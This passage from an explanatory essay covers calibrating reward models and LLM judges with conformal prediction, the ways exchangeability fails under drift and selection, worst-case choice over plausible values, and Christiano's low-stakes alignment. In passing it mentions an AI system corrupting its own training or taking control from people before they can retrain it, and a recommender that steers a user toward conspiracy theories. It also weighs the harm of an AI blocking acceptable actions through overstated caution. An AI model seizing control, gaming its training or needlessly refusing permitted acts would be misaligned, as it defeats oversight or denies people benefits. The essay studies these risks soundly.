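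Other recent tests found similar results. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) applied conformal prediction to judges that score a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. At a 95% target, Llama 3.1's lists of candidate scores included the right one 99.3% of the time, but they contained 4.29 of the five possible scores on average. *RewardUQ* found that no method of estimating uncertainty was consistently best and that the choice of starting model mattered most. Larger models gained less than expected, which *RewardUQ* attributed to overconfidence. It did not test any of the methods while training a policy.

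Abstention is more useful when a better judge is available for the hard cases. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) passed uncertain comparisons from a fast reward model to a slower, stronger language model. This clearly beat passing on the same number of randomly chosen comparisons. The approach saves human effort, although the stronger model may share the reward model's mistakes.

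### When new cases differ from the old

Conformal guarantees depend on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint probability. Badshah and colleagues ensure this by splitting each dataset at random into calibration and test halves, but the condition can fail when the method is used in practice.

One is drift. If Maria's values change after the calibration in March, her surprise scores in May may be higher than any from March, and a new score is no longer equally likely to fall at every rank among the March scores. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) give recent calibration cases more weight and prove that this reduces the loss of coverage, though it may not prevent it. Other methods adjust the cut-off as feedback arrives and don't assume that the source stays the same. *Online Conformal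 Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) compares several, all of which need to see at least some of the outcomes. These methods control how often the lists fail over a series of cases, which is of little help if a single failure can't be undone.

The other is selection. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) considers a model that learns from measured molecules and then helps to choose new ones. The new molecules follow the same chemistry as the old ones, but they are not a random sample, because they were chosen using the model's predictions. Training a policy on a reward model similarly selects replies using the reward model's predictions.

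In the earlier example, all but one in 1,000 candidate plans had exactly the right score. Someone who calibrated on a large random sample with a 99% target would find no error at the cut-off and conclude that the true value equals the score. That conclusion is right for 99.9% of random plans, but only 37% of the time when the system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000.

If the designers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can correct for it. Suppose hard comparisons made up 10% of the calibration set but make up 50% in use, and the right answer is on the list for 96% of easy comparisons and 36% of hard ones. Coverage then falls from 90% in calibration to 66% in use. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee by weighting each calibration case by how much more common its kind has become, so each hard comparison gets a weight of five. This requires the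 relation between inputs and labels to stay the same, so it doesn't help with Maria. The weights are also difficult to calculate for anything as complicated as a reply or a plan. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which treats policy optimisation as a case of such feedback, says that this difficulty has held back practical use.

A simpler remedy is to finish training the policy, then have people judge a few hundred of the replies or plans it selects, and calibrate on those. Later selections are exchangeable with the calibration cases until somebody retrains the policy or people's preferences change. This remedy still depends on the judges being able to recognise a bad plan.

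### Choosing for the worst plausible values

A system can also act cautiously without asking anyone. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be a set of value functions that people might plausibly hold, and let $J_U(\pi)$ be how well a policy $\pi$ does according to the value function $U$. Worst-case choice picks the policy whose lowest result is highest:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{U \in \mathcal{U}}\; J_U(\pi)$$

Suppose a machine is deciding what a town should do with a damp field, and each value function gives 0 points to leaving the field alone:

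| | Housing | Recreation | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build flats | 10 | 2 | −50 |
| Make a park | 4 | 6 | −5 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the set of value functions contains only housing and recreation, the machine chooses the park, whose worst result is 4. If it also contains wildlife, the machine leaves the field alone. When the right value function is in the set, the result can't be worse than doing nothing, because doing nothing is an option and scores 0 under every value function. But if the town cares most about wildlife and the set omits it, this protection is lost, and the machine will make the park and lose 5 points.

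Adding more value functions reduces that risk but rules out more actions. A single value function that treats every change to the field as wrong would stop both projects, just as inaction was so often the result when a policy had to satisfy every version of a person. Investigation can help, because a survey showing that nothing rare lives in the field might remove the wildlife objection.

Conformal prediction is one way to build the set from data. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) judges each action by its worst result over the outcomes on a conformal list. Liu and colleagues do something similar for preferences, keeping every set of reward differences that would make the answers on the list sufficiently likely and training a policy to do well on the worst of them. In one simple setting, they keep every reward function that scores reply $A$ at least as high as $B$ if the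 list contains only $A$, and every reward function if it contains both replies.

They prove that the true reward differences fall outside the set with a probability of at most

$$\alpha\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the failure rate they aim for, $\gamma$ is the smaller failure rate of the conformal lists, and $\Delta$ is the average gap between the preference model's probabilities and people's real ones. If $\alpha$ is 20%, $\gamma$ is 10% and the preference model is exactly right, the limit is 20%. The Bradley-Terry model of two groups' opinions on career advice was off by 18 percentage points on every pair, and an average error of that size would raise the limit to 56%. The method's measured benefits are small so far. In a test on rankings of six replies, it shortened the conformal lists by 2.8% compared with ordinary training and picked the better of two replies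 66.6% of the time instead of 66.5%. Liu and colleagues also prove that the caution can introduce a bias that more unlabelled training data doesn't remove.

Armstrong considers a related approach in *All I know is Goodhart*, where the machine averages over the possible errors in its score instead of assuming the worst. If errors in opposite directions are equally likely, they cancel, and the machine maximises the score exactly as before. But people usually know that the errors are not symmetrical. For example, a factory that wants nails but counts straight pieces of metal will do badly if it maximises the count. The opposite error would require its real goal to be twice the metal minus the nails, which nobody wants. Ruling out such goals changes what the machine does. A reader replied that this helps only if the possible errors have some known structure. Otherwise, the machine can find another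 way to get a very high score that the restriction doesn't cover.

### Cheap mistakes and costly refusals

Most decisions have much lower stakes than draining a wetland. If a music service plays a song that a listener dislikes, she skips it, and asking her permission for each song would annoy her more. This fits the threshold formula. When both kinds of error are equally bad, asking is worthwhile only if it is less than half as bad as an error.

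Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines a setting in which this holds throughout. In *low stakes alignment*, a situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can matter, $k$ the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and $T$ the total number. The aim is to lose no more, compared with a system that always acts as people would want, than some constant times

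$$\rho\, k\, \sqrt{T}$$

If a decision matters by at most 1 point, retraining takes 100 decisions, and the constant is taken as 1, the loss per decision is about 0.1 points over a million decisions and 0.01 over a hundred million. The system may do badly at first on new kinds of cases, but it then learns from them. Designers don't have to foresee every unusual case, so distribution shift and rare errors matter much less. Christiano notes that the bound has been proved only for simpler models than neural networks, though he expects something like it to hold for them.

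This is a strong reply to anyone who would hold every use of a preference learner to the 99.9% threshold, and it probably covers most of what recommender systems and chatbots do in a day. Christiano says it holds only if no system can corrupt its own training or take control from people before they can retrain it. He adds that a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. The argument also assumes that there is a good objective to retrain towards, and he chose the low-stakes setting to study how to find one. Bob's recommender causes trouble even in that setting, because each conspiracy theory it shows him is a small decision and the engineers see nothing wrong in his new ratings.

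Blocking acts can also do harm, and overstating the danger of permitting them can lead to more harm overall. Suppose a machine must permit or block 10,000 acts, each 99% likely to be acceptable, and its designers say that wrongly permitting an act is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking one. It blocks them all. If each wrongly blocked act counts as one point of harm, the expected harm is 9,900 points. If wrongly permitting an act is really only 50 times as bad, permitting them all would have led to an expected 5,000. In medicine, the blocked acts might include treatments that would have saved people. Dai's complaint that a permanently fuzzy goal wastes resources was also about losses from caution.

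These costs are easy to miss because they are forgone benefits. Elkan found that a well-known dataset of German loan applicants handles them incorrectly. Its cost table assigns 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to lending to one. Refusing doesn't change the bank's position, but lending to someone who repays improves it, so the table measures the two outcomes from different baselines. Elkan advises measuring every outcome from the position before the decision.

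Designers could let a system act freely where mistakes do little harm and can be corrected, and require high confidence or a person's approval elsewhere. But something has to sort acts into these two groups, and sorting mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Asking about a song wastes a few seconds, while acting freely on the wetland could wipe out a species.
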